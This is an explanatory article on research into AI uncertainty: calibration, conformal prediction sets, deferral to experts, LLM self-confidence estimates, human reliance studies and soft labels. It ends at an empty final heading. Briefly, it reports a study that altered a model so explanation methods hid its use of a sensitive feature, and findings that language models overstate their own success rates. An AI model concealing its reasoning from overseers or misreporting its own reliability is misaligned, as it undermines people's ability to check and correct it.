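# Uncertainty as Transparency and Human-AI Collaboration: Research from the Cambridge Machine Learning Group

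## What does it mean to treat uncertainty as a form of transparency?

Machine-learning models use data about a case to make a prediction, such as a diagnosis or a forecast of crime in a city, and many can attach a probability to it. People who treat uncertainty as a form of transparency think developers should disclose how uncertain a model's predictions are, alongside any explanation of them. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, a review they presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society in May 2021.

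Umang Bhatt wrote the 2021 paper as a doctoral student in the University of Cambridge's Machine Learning Group, supervised by Adrian Weller. On his own page, Bhatt now lists himself as an assistant professor in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Katherine Collins did not co-write the paper but led much of the work that followed, including studies of how uncertain people are when they label data. Collins names Weller as her doctoral supervisor too, and Weller (2026), in *Adrian Weller*, lists her as now at MIT. Weller is a director of research at Cambridge and heads work on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science.

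The 2021 paper reviews research from machine learning, psychology, design and fairness, and includes no new study. Its fifteen authors came from nine institutions, including IBM Research, Intel Labs and the non-profit Partnership on AI, so it is not solely Cambridge's work. Much of its evidence about people comes from research on medical risk, weather and climate, so applying it to machine-learning tools requires some extrapolation.

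### From explanation to uncertainty

Bhatt and colleagues distinguish procedural transparency from algorithmic transparency. Procedural transparency is openness about how developers made a model, for instance by releasing code or documenting the data, while algorithmic transparency concerns how the finished model behaves. Researchers had mostly treated algorithmic transparency as a matter of explaining predictions. Two earlier papers that Bhatt and Weller co-wrote describe problems with such explanations, according to the abstracts that the University of Cambridge group posts. One, a survey of organisations, found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging a model and never reached the people it affected. In the other, the researchers altered a trained model so that popular explanation methods no longer revealed its use of a sensitive feature, with little change in its accuracy.

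The objection in the 2021 paper is broader because it applies to honest explanations too. Its running example is a hospital tool that uses test results and family history to estimate the probability that a patient has breast cancer. A doctor might learn from an explanation that one test result lowered the estimate, but not whether the developers had trained the tool on enough similar patients for the estimate to be reliable. Two patients may both get the answer "no cancer", one with a probability of 97% and the other with 55%, and a doctor who sees only the answer and the explanation will treat them alike.

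Transparency is supposed to let people understand, improve and contest predictions, so they need to know when a prediction is likely to be wrong. An uncertainty estimate can help them judge this if the estimate is itself accurate. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues point out, it gives people false information. This is why the paper's subtitle lists measuring and communicating uncertainty as well as using it. Uncertainty estimates can also be abused, as explanations can. Weller co-wrote a 2025 paper on cryptographic ways to prevent misuse of a model's option to abstain.

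### Ambiguous data and disagreeing models

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a clinical test is unreliable, collecting more results from it doesn't make each result less doubtful, though a better test would help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model fits the data. It tends to be high where examples are sparse, and more data can reduce it.

Suppose a developer builds an ensemble by training two models on the same records and averaging their outputs. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the uncertainty here and is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and 0 for a certain one.

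| Ensemble | Model 1 (cancer/healthy) | Model 2 (cancer/healthy) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Opposed | 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Both ensembles average 50%, so a doctor who saw only that number could not tell them apart. Bhatt and colleagues give the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average of the models' separate entropies is the aleatoric part. The difference, which is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, is the epistemic part. A different test is the sensible response when every model predicts about 50%, but when the models make opposing predictions, the developer should collect more records of such patients to find out which model is right.

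This split is still the usual one, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls it standard for several tasks, such as choosing which examples to label next. It has also been heavily criticized. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider the same case, in which only two models remain plausible and they contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible. They also report measurements by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so in practice they carried nearly the same information. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), existing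 epistemic estimators perform close to chance when the data are themselves ambiguous. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites a finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that epistemic estimates can shrink as models grow, even when training data are scarce.

These results weaken any advice that depends on distinguishing between kinds of uncertainty, including some of the paper's advice on fairness, but they do not affect the case for disclosing total uncertainty.

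### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right: of all the claims a model makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be true. A popular summary is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

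ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

In an example with 100 predictions, the model made 60 at 90% confidence and got 48 right, or 80%, a gap of 0.10. It made the other 40 at 70% confidence and got 30 right, or 75%, a gap of 0.05. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. The model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the gaps do not cancel out because the formula uses their absolute values.

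A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If 12% of a clinic's patients have cancer, a tool that outputs 12% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help doctors distinguish those who have cancer from those who don't. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want calibration reported together with accuracy, or a score that covers both, such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The 12% tool would score about 0.106, while a tool that always gave the right answer with certainty would score zero.

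### Fairness, decisions and trust

The first use Bhatt and colleagues propose for uncertainty is finding unfairness. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so a training set may include few young patients, and a model trained on it may make more errors on them. The paper classes this as epistemic uncertainty. It suggests that developers test the model on data that match the patients it will be used for, identify the groups with high epistemic uncertainty and collect more records from them. Antorán, Bhatt, Weller and two co-authors had built a method called CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) to find which features of a case make a model uncertain. It searches for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model more confident. In a user study, CLUE helped practitioners understand which patterns in the input caused the uncertainty.

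Bias in measurement is harder to catch this way. The review cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and severely underpredicted illness among Black patients. Bhatt and colleagues classify such cases as aleatoric uncertainty and recommend a better model of the noise. But a model can predict spending confidently and with perfect calibration even when spending is a poor measure of illness, so someone has to know already that the label is wrong. The advice on missing groups has a different weakness, because it relies on the kind of epistemic estimates that later work found unreliable.

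The case for decision making is the firmest of the three, because it rests on arithmetic. Given a probability for each outcome and a cost for each combination of action and outcome, decision theory recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that a missed cancer costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Let p be the probability of cancer. Reporting "healthy" has an expected cost of 100p, and reporting "cancer" has an expected cost of 1 − p. Reporting cancer is cheaper when

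1 − p < 100p, that is, when p > 1/101, or about 1%.

Among 1,000 patients with a 2% risk of cancer, for example, 20 have it. Telling all of them they are healthy results in a loss of 2,000 units, while telling all of them they may have cancer results in a loss of 980. A model that reported only the more likely outcome would tell them all they are healthy.

The rule requires predictions to be especially well calibrated near the threshold. A tool that outputs 0.5% for patients whose real risk is 2% puts them on the wrong side of it. An expected calibration error computed over ten equal-width bins could miss this, because all predictions from 0 to 10% fall into the same bin.

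Few hospitals would let a tool issue diagnoses on this basis, and Bhatt and colleagues consider it more reasonable for a medical professional to step in where the system is likely to be wrong. They call this the "reject option", though passing a case to a human without a model prediction is now more commonly called deferral. Decision theory can also set the thresholds for deferral. Suppose that a doctor's review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm and that the doctor is always right. Reporting "healthy" is then better on average than a review only if the probability of cancer is below 0.2%, and reporting "cancer" is better only if it is above 80%. Every patient in between should go to the doctor. Real doctors make mistakes, which makes review less worthwhile and narrows this range. Calibration matters too, because an underconfident tool wastes doctors' time on cases it had right, while an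 overconfident one acts on predictions when it should have deferred.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) extend this idea in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They consider the aleatoric–epistemic distinction too crude because each term covers several different quantities. They propose starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker still expects after choosing the best available action. With the losses in the cancer example above, this is 0.5 for a patient at 50% and 0.99 for a patient at 1%. Entropy gives the opposite ranking, with 1 bit for the first patient and 0.08 bits for the second. A hospital that deferred its highest-entropy cases would send the 50% patient to a doctor first, although the decision is closer for the 1% patient. The right measure of uncertainty therefore depends on what the reader has to decide, which fits the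 2021 paper's advice to choose measures by their use.

Bhatt and colleagues call the effect of uncertainty on trust an open question. They borrow a model by Lee and See, in which people judge an automated system by its competence, its developers' intentions and its predictability. "We speculate", they write, that uncertainty estimates bear on all three. Very wide error bars might make a tool look incompetent, while hiding uncertainty might make its developers look dishonest. They also imagine a tool that shows 95% intervals for the stage of a patient's cancer. So many healthy patients might fall inside the range for early cancer that doctors would come to override the tool every time, and a narrower interval might serve them better. The summary box at the end of the section goes further, claiming that uncertainty estimates "can enhance transparency by ensuring trust formation", but nothing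 in the review supports "ensuring".

"Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency" argues that disclosing uncertainty should produce appropriate trust rather than more trust, and that a good estimate should help people tell the cases a model handles well from those it handles badly. By that standard, a display may succeed even if it makes doctors rely on a tool less, and making them like the tool more is not enough. Bhatt, Weller and others later ran experiments on whether disclosure also leads people to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

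### Getting the number across

Even a calibrated probability can mislead readers, and the paper cites evidence of this. In a 2010 survey of Americans and Germans by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 20% could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the biggest risk, and almost 30% could not pick the largest of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Some people think 10 in 100 is a bigger risk than 1 in 10. People also tend to overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones, which is a problem for a diagnostic tool with a threshold near 1%. Framing also affects judgment. An 80% chance of survival sounds better than a 20% chance of death, so the paper proposes stating both.

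Words are easier to read than numbers but mean different things to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what the phrase meant in the panel's report, respondents took it to mean about 60%. Bhatt and colleagues advise giving the word and the number together where possible. They prefer verbal scales that come with definitions, such as GRADE, a medical system that rates the quality of evidence for treatments in four categories, from high to very low, and states what each requires.

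Pictures can help too. An icon array draws, say, 100 small figures and colours in those who will fall ill, so readers can see both the number affected and the whole group. A quantile dot plot stacks dots that each represent an equal share of the possible outcomes. Kay and colleagues found that people read probabilities more accurately from it than from a smooth density curve. Hypothetical outcome plots show random draws one after another as an animation. People compared two or three uncertain quantities more accurately with these plots than with error bars, but needed more time and attention to do so.

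These results do not settle what a hospital should display on screen. Kale and colleagues found that the best display for judging the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision, and most of the studies tested one task on one kind of audience. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise designers to treat the findings as hypotheses, find out what problem users have, and then test a display with those users during their ordinary work. They cite field research by Yang and colleagues on a clinical tool that did well in the laboratory but that clinicians rejected because they saw little need for it, did not trust its output, and found it hard to use where they worked.

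### What numbers leave out

Four years later, Bhatt co-wrote a paper that is much more skeptical of quantifying uncertainty. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the doubts that matter most in medicine, teaching and law cannot be expressed as probabilities. It accepts that some can, such as a 70% likelihood of bacterial infection given the symptoms and test results. It contrasts this with a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints, in a pattern that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to interpret symptoms that trauma may have shaped, what to write in a record that could itself endanger the patient, and whether to ask about abuse directly. More facts would not necessarily resolve this uncertainty, because competent people can legitimately interpret the same situation differently. The paper calls this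 hermeneutic uncertainty and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty.

They worry that systems which express only what can be counted will draw attention away from the rest, and that professionals will gradually lose the ability to notice it. As a remedy, they propose "participatory refinement". Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates, for example, would together decide when a system should raise a concern about possible abuse and how to word it, and would keep revising both decisions. Sylvie Delacroix, the lead author and a professor of digital law at King's College London, gave a more everyday example in an interview, Flynn's *Beyond Quantification* (2026). A general practitioner notices that an AI system's answer left out key diagnostic tools, flags it, and works out with other practitioners how the system should signal that an answer is incomplete.

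Kirchhof and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the technical side. They want systems built on language models to ask follow-up questions when a request is unclear, and to explain why they are unsure and what information would help.

The 2021 position has a good reply, because its decision rule separates the probability of each outcome, which a model can estimate, from how bad each mistake would be, which people have to specify. Much of the doctor's difficulty is in judging how bad it is to record a suspicion that turns out false, or to miss real abuse. That is a question of values, which the rule does not leave to the model. A profession that met to settle how its tools should communicate could begin by debating those values. The advice to study users before designing a display already points towards the participation that Delacroix and colleagues ask for, and GRADE shows that medicine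 can express uncertainty in agreed words without giving up definitions. Numbers also have an advantage over prompts in prose, because anyone with the records can check whether the numbers were right. The misreading of "very likely" shows that people outside a committee can misunderstand even the words it chose carefully.

The reply works less well when the doctor cannot yet list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. A patient whose story changes from visit to visit may be such a case. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the system might invite the doctor to give the patient more time to talk, but they report no trial of such a prompt, whether against a calibrated probability of abuse or any other alternative.

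## Does showing people a model's uncertainty improve their decisions?

Showing people a model's uncertainty often changes how much they trust the model and when they follow it, but it improves their decisions less reliably. The experiments mostly test lists of possible answers and statements of confidence. Accuracy has tended to rise when the display flagged the model's mistakes and the person could do better on those cases without its help.

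### Conformal prediction

A model that is unsure can give a prediction set, a list of possible answers, instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the true answer at a rate the developer sets in advance, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 99 scans that doctors have already diagnosed and that the model did not train on. The developer runs the model on each scan and records the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. The tenth-lowest of these 99 scores, say 0.15, becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the tool then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10 in 100 chance of falling below the threshold and off the list. With n held-out cases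 and an error rate of α, the rule is:

threshold = the correct-answer score ranked α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounding the rank down

prediction set = every answer that scores at least the threshold

The argument holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. Bad probabilities make the lists longer, but the lists still contain the correct answer 90% of the time.

That 90% is an average over patients and is not guaranteed for any one patient. If a hospital has 800 older women whose sets are right 95% of the time and 200 younger women whose sets are right 70% of the time, the overall rate is (760 + 140) ÷ 1,000, or 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new patients differ from those the developer used to set the threshold.

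### More trust, the same accuracy

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether showing people a list of possible labels helps them. They recruited 30 people online to label 18 images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For each image, half the participants saw the model's top answer, and the other half saw a conformal set, which is a list of labels with a stated 90% chance of containing the true one. Participants gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

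| Measure | Top answer | Prediction set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness of the predictions | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Confidence in own answers | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |

People liked the sets more and trusted the model more, but labelled the images no better. This could weaken human oversight, because a supervisor who trusts a tool more will probably check it less. A hospital that chose the display its doctors preferred would have picked the sets and gained no accuracy. The 2021 paper's standard was appropriate trust, and a higher trust score can't show whether that trust is appropriate.

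Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that, with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Babbar and colleagues also picked six of the 18 images because the model's top answer was wrong while the set contained the right one. On the other 12, the top answer was right and the set contained it. The sets therefore included the right answer for all 18 images, although sets with a true 90% rate would miss it on about two. Some of the extra trust in the sets may have been justified, because they were better than the single answers on these images, but it would be too much trust for a tool that misses one case in ten. The selection also made it easier for the sets to raise accuracy, which makes the tie more striking.

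### Deferring cases to shorten the lists

The lists of labels that conformal prediction produces can be impractically long. When Babbar and colleagues applied a common conformal method to a CIFAR-100 model that was about 65% accurate, a fifth of the images got more than 15 labels each. Their remedy, D-CP, combines conformal prediction with deferral to an expert. The model learns from examples of where experts succeed and fail which cases to defer. The developer then removes the deferred cases from the held-out data and recalculates the conformal threshold on the rest.

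In the hospital example, suppose the rule defers 20 of the 99 held-out scans, mostly ones where the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. Of the 79 scores left, the eighth-lowest now sets the threshold, because 8 in 80 is again 10%. With so many low scores gone, it might be 0.35 where it used to be 0.15. Take a new scan that the tool does not defer:

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Listed at 0.15? | Listed at 0.35? |
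|---|---|---|---|
| Benign cyst | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Infection | 0.20 | Yes | No |

The list shrinks from three diagnoses to one even though the model's scores for the scan haven't changed. The 90% guarantee still holds, but only for the cases the tool doesn't defer, and only if the deferral rule uses the scan and not the true diagnosis.

The example also shows that a shorter list can leave out a serious diagnosis. If the model's probabilities are right, one patient in four with a scan like this has cancer, but the doctor sees only "benign cyst". Given how the 2021 paper's cancer example weighs different errors, a 25% risk is far above the level that calls for action. Standard conformal prediction counts every miss equally, so a hospital would have to add those weights separately.

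Babbar and colleagues offer a proof that the lists get shorter on average whenever the model does better on the cases it keeps than on all cases. The proof assumes that a higher average score means a higher threshold, which is not always true. Deferring middling cases can raise the average without changing the lowest scores, which determine the threshold. In their tests, deferring 20% of CIFAR-100 images still cut the average list from 3.75 labels to 2.36, and lists also shrank on CIFAR-10H, a dataset with labels from many people. With a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time, the combined accuracy of model and expert on CIFAR-100 rose from 65% to 72%.

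The paper reports 120 participants across its human experiments, 60 of them in the test of D-CP. Each labelled 15 images with the help of either ordinary conformal sets or D-CP. Accuracy was 0.76 with D-CP and 0.67 with ordinary sets (p = 0.002), and trust and usefulness were also higher with D-CP. The researchers again chose the images with the method in mind. For 12 images, both sets contained the true label and the D-CP set was shorter. For the other three, D-CP deferred and the ordinary set contained only wrong labels.

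Those three images account for a good part of the gain. On the other 12, accuracy was 0.88 against 0.81, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the list didn't include the right answer, 93% of people's responses were wrong labels from the list. For an image of a forest, the list was "willow tree", "snake", "ray", "crocodile" and "lizard". People who got no suggestion for these images did better, though the averages imply that they were right only about 28% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a misleading list can do harm and that showing no list is sometimes better. It doesn't show how often D-CP would help on unselected images.

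### Larger trials of prediction sets

Two larger, preregistered experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) criticise Babbar and colleagues for hand-picking images, since a conformal guarantee no longer applies to a selected sample. They drew their test cases at random and assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Within each task, people got no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. They matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct answer equally often.

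People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three answers on every task (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), and more accurate than with no help. The sets were shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length showed people the model's uncertainty. The benefit was largest where the set held one answer. When the researchers lengthened the average set on the emotion task from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% with a fixed list of three.

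This trial is the best evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions, but none of its groups saw a single answer, so it does not test the comparison in which Babbar and colleagues found a tie. People also did not always improve on the model's accuracy. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people with conformal sets, and the model alone was also more accurate on the Wikipedia task.

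Zhang and colleagues did include a single-answer group. Their 599 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Depending on their group, participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Twelve of the photographs were heavily distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow, in ways the model had not been trained on.

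| Accuracy | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Distorted, hard for the model, about 30 labels in the set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard for the model, about 91 labels in the set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Seeing any prediction helped people a great deal overall, and the choice of display made little difference on average, but its effects were opposite for easy and hard images. On distorted images that were easy for the model, people did best with the top answer (90%) and worst with the sets (80%). On the hard ones, the model's top answer was almost always wrong, and showing it made people less accurate than giving them no help. The sets did not cause this drop, but with about 91 labels to read, people did no better than those who had only the photograph. The researchers suggest that withholding predictions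 might be wiser for such images.

### Teaching a language model to estimate its own accuracy

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the probability of its exact words is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, including Collins, Bhatt and Weller, trained models to estimate directly how likely an answer is to be right.

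The model first answers many questions, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. The researchers then show the model each question with its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and train the model to give a high probability to "yes" when the grader marked the answer right. This training, known as fine-tuning, adjusts only a small set of added parameters. A penalty keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those it gave before. The average calibration error was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it.

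The main experiments used about 20,000 graded answers, but about 1,000 were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model to state a percentage. A hospital or law firm could plausibly grade 1,000 answers in its own field. The estimates also worked on unfamiliar subjects, though less reliably on programming. On programming questions, they separated right from wrong answers better for all three models tested, but calibration improved for only one model and got slightly worse for the other two.

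This skill has little to do with self-knowledge, despite the paper's title. Mistral 7B learned to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 could judge its own. A model trained with wrong answers swapped in for the real ones still did moderately well, so part of the skill is recognising which questions tend to cause mistakes. For oversight, an organisation could therefore use a model it controls to estimate the reliability of one it can't inspect.

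### What people did with the confidence scores

Kapoor and colleagues then ran a study with 181 people in the United States, about 20 for each version of the display. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from a widely used test of academic knowledge, and most saw a language model's answer with a confidence score beside it. The scores came from the fine-tuned method, a simple prompt, or a random number generator. After each question, participants learned whether they had answered correctly.

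People shown fine-tuned scores agreed with the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. People shown random scores agreed about as often whether the score was high or low. Scores from the simple prompt were so similar that people could learn almost nothing from them. Average accuracy was about the same across these versions, and the scores helped the people who had been performing worst the most.

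People ignored random confidence scores, which is encouraging, but the feedback probably helped them do so. Someone who sees the model fail at 95% confidence and succeed at 10% soon learns to disregard the score. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and could follow a meaningless score in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary and note that the questions were hard for non-experts. One participant wrote that they relied on the AI "regardless" when they had no idea of the answer.

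### How well newer models judge themselves

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still misjudge their own reliability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell with each successive Claude model, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

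The researchers also offered the models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices made sense given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have refused.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model must find it among 24. GPT-4.1 assigned its moves an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice fell to a realistic 55%, but these estimates only weakly distinguished right moves from wrong ones. The models also seldom expressed uncertainty, asking for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. Stronger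 models have appeared since and may do better.

### Why people can follow confidence and gain nothing

Suppose a model is highly confident in 50 cases out of 100 and gets 45 of them right. It has low confidence in the other 50 and gets 25 right. A person who always accepts its answers scores 70. A person who follows the confidence display accepts the first 50 answers and decides the rest alone, and the result depends on how good that person is at the cases the model finds hard:

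| Person's accuracy on the low-confidence cases | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 60 |
| 50% | 70 |
| 70% | 80 |

The person behaves the same way in every row, and the display shows the model's uncertainty accurately. The display helps only if the person has knowledge that the model lacks. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by another team in which people relied more on confident predictions than on doubtful ones, but their decisions did not improve because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

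*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a language model's answers with explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured these judgments by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

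On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better information about the model's uncertainty would not have improved many of these decisions, because the participants knew too little to answer well themselves. If the experiment had allowed them to look something up or ask an expert, that information could still have helped them decide when to do so.

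Steyvers and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this result from responses they had already collected, and nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

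Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from a puzzle task with an AI and asked how they would respond to each of the AI's moves. People who saw the AI's normal messages accepted 78% of wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Another group saw a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves. This group accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones.

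The researchers had placed those expressions of doubt using the known answers, which no real system would have, so each one marked a mistake. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people became warier but did not make better decisions. The model's beliefs about the moves in this part of the study had an AUC of 0.5, so the expressions of doubt were close to random and nobody could have made good use of them. The more practical lesson is that precise descriptions help, since a person who knows which piece the AI picked can compare it with the one they asked for.

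These disappointing results are typical of human-AI teams. In a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks (cited in Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*).

### Choosing the support and measuring overreliance

If the value of a prediction depends on who sees it, a system could decide when to show one. Bhatt, Collins, Weller and four co-authors proposed this in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023). Their tool, Modiste, tries different kinds of support with each person, such as a model's prediction or no help, and learns which works best for that person on each type of question.

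Suppose a person gets 90% of maths questions and 40% of biology questions right, while a model gets 30% and 90%. Over equal numbers of each, the person alone averages 65% and the model alone 60%. A system that showed the model's answers only for biology could bring the person to 90% in both subjects, if they accepted those answers. The person wouldn't have to interpret a confidence score, but the system needs prompt feedback on which answers were right, and it makes poor choices while it learns. Users also no longer decide when to consult the model, which fits poorly with the argument for transparency.

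Kapoor and colleagues borrowed reliance sensibility, a single-number measure of appropriate reliance, from this work. It is the share of cases in which a person either sided with the model when it was right or departed from its answer when it was wrong. People who never check the model's answers can still score well. If a model is right 90 times in 100, someone who accepts every answer scores 90% and catches none of its mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting separately how often people accept right and wrong answers.

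Collins and Bhatt also co-wrote a 2025 position paper arguing that measuring and reducing overreliance, or relying on language models beyond their capabilities, should become central to how developers study and release these models. For a hospital, that would mean testing doctors on cases where the tool is known to be wrong. An accurate tool makes few mistakes in ordinary use, so the hospital would have to collect these cases deliberately.

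## Can models learn from what people are unsure about?

Models can learn from people's doubts as well as from their answers. When researchers train an image classifier on how unsure people were, its probabilities come closer to human judgments of ambiguous images, and it often becomes slightly more accurate. But people take longer to express doubt than to give one answer, and automatic methods bring some of the same gains.

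### What a hard label loses

Most classifiers learn from hard labels, which name one class for each example. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Researchers usually make one by asking many people for a single answer each and counting the votes. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 answers, about 51 per image, from 2,571 people and called the result CIFAR-10H.

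Training on these labels instead of the original hard ones raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On less familiar pictures, such as zebras that the model had to classify as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The models also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

A vote count records disagreement between people but misses doubt that they share. Imagine 51 people looking at a blurred animal, each 51% sure that it is a cat and 49% sure that it is a dog. They all answer "cat", so the label is 100% cat, and a model trained on it learns to be certain about an image that nobody was certain about. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, use this argument to propose asking each person for probabilities and averaging them. With M annotators,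 the two methods are:

pooled hard labels: P(class) = number of people who chose the class ÷ M

pooled soft labels: P(class) = sum of the probabilities people gave the class ÷ M

The second formula gives 51% cat and 49% dog. If everyone puts all their probability on one class, the two formulas give the same label.

### Asking each person for probabilities

To build the CIFAR-10S dataset, Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people online to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with about six people per image. They chose 886 of the images because the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about them most. For each image, participants gave the most likely class and its probability, optionally a second class and its probability, and any classes that the image definitely did not show.

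These answers often leave some probability unassigned. If someone gives 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the researchers have to decide where the other 10% goes. They can divide it equally among the other eight classes, or only among those the person did not rule out. Here is the result if the person ruled out all six animals:

| Method | Truck | Automobile | Airplane | Ship | Each animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
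| Equal shares for all eight | 70% | 20% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Equal shares for the two not ruled out | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

CIFAR-10S uses the second method, which keeps the person's knowledge that a blurred truck might be a ship but not a frog.

The percentages are harder to interpret because the researchers asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond, which earlier studies had found produces more representative answers. A percentage could therefore reflect a person's own doubt or their prediction of how others would answer. In the cat and dog example, someone who was unsure but expected everyone to choose "cat" might enter 100%, and the shared doubt would again go unrecorded.

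### What the models gained

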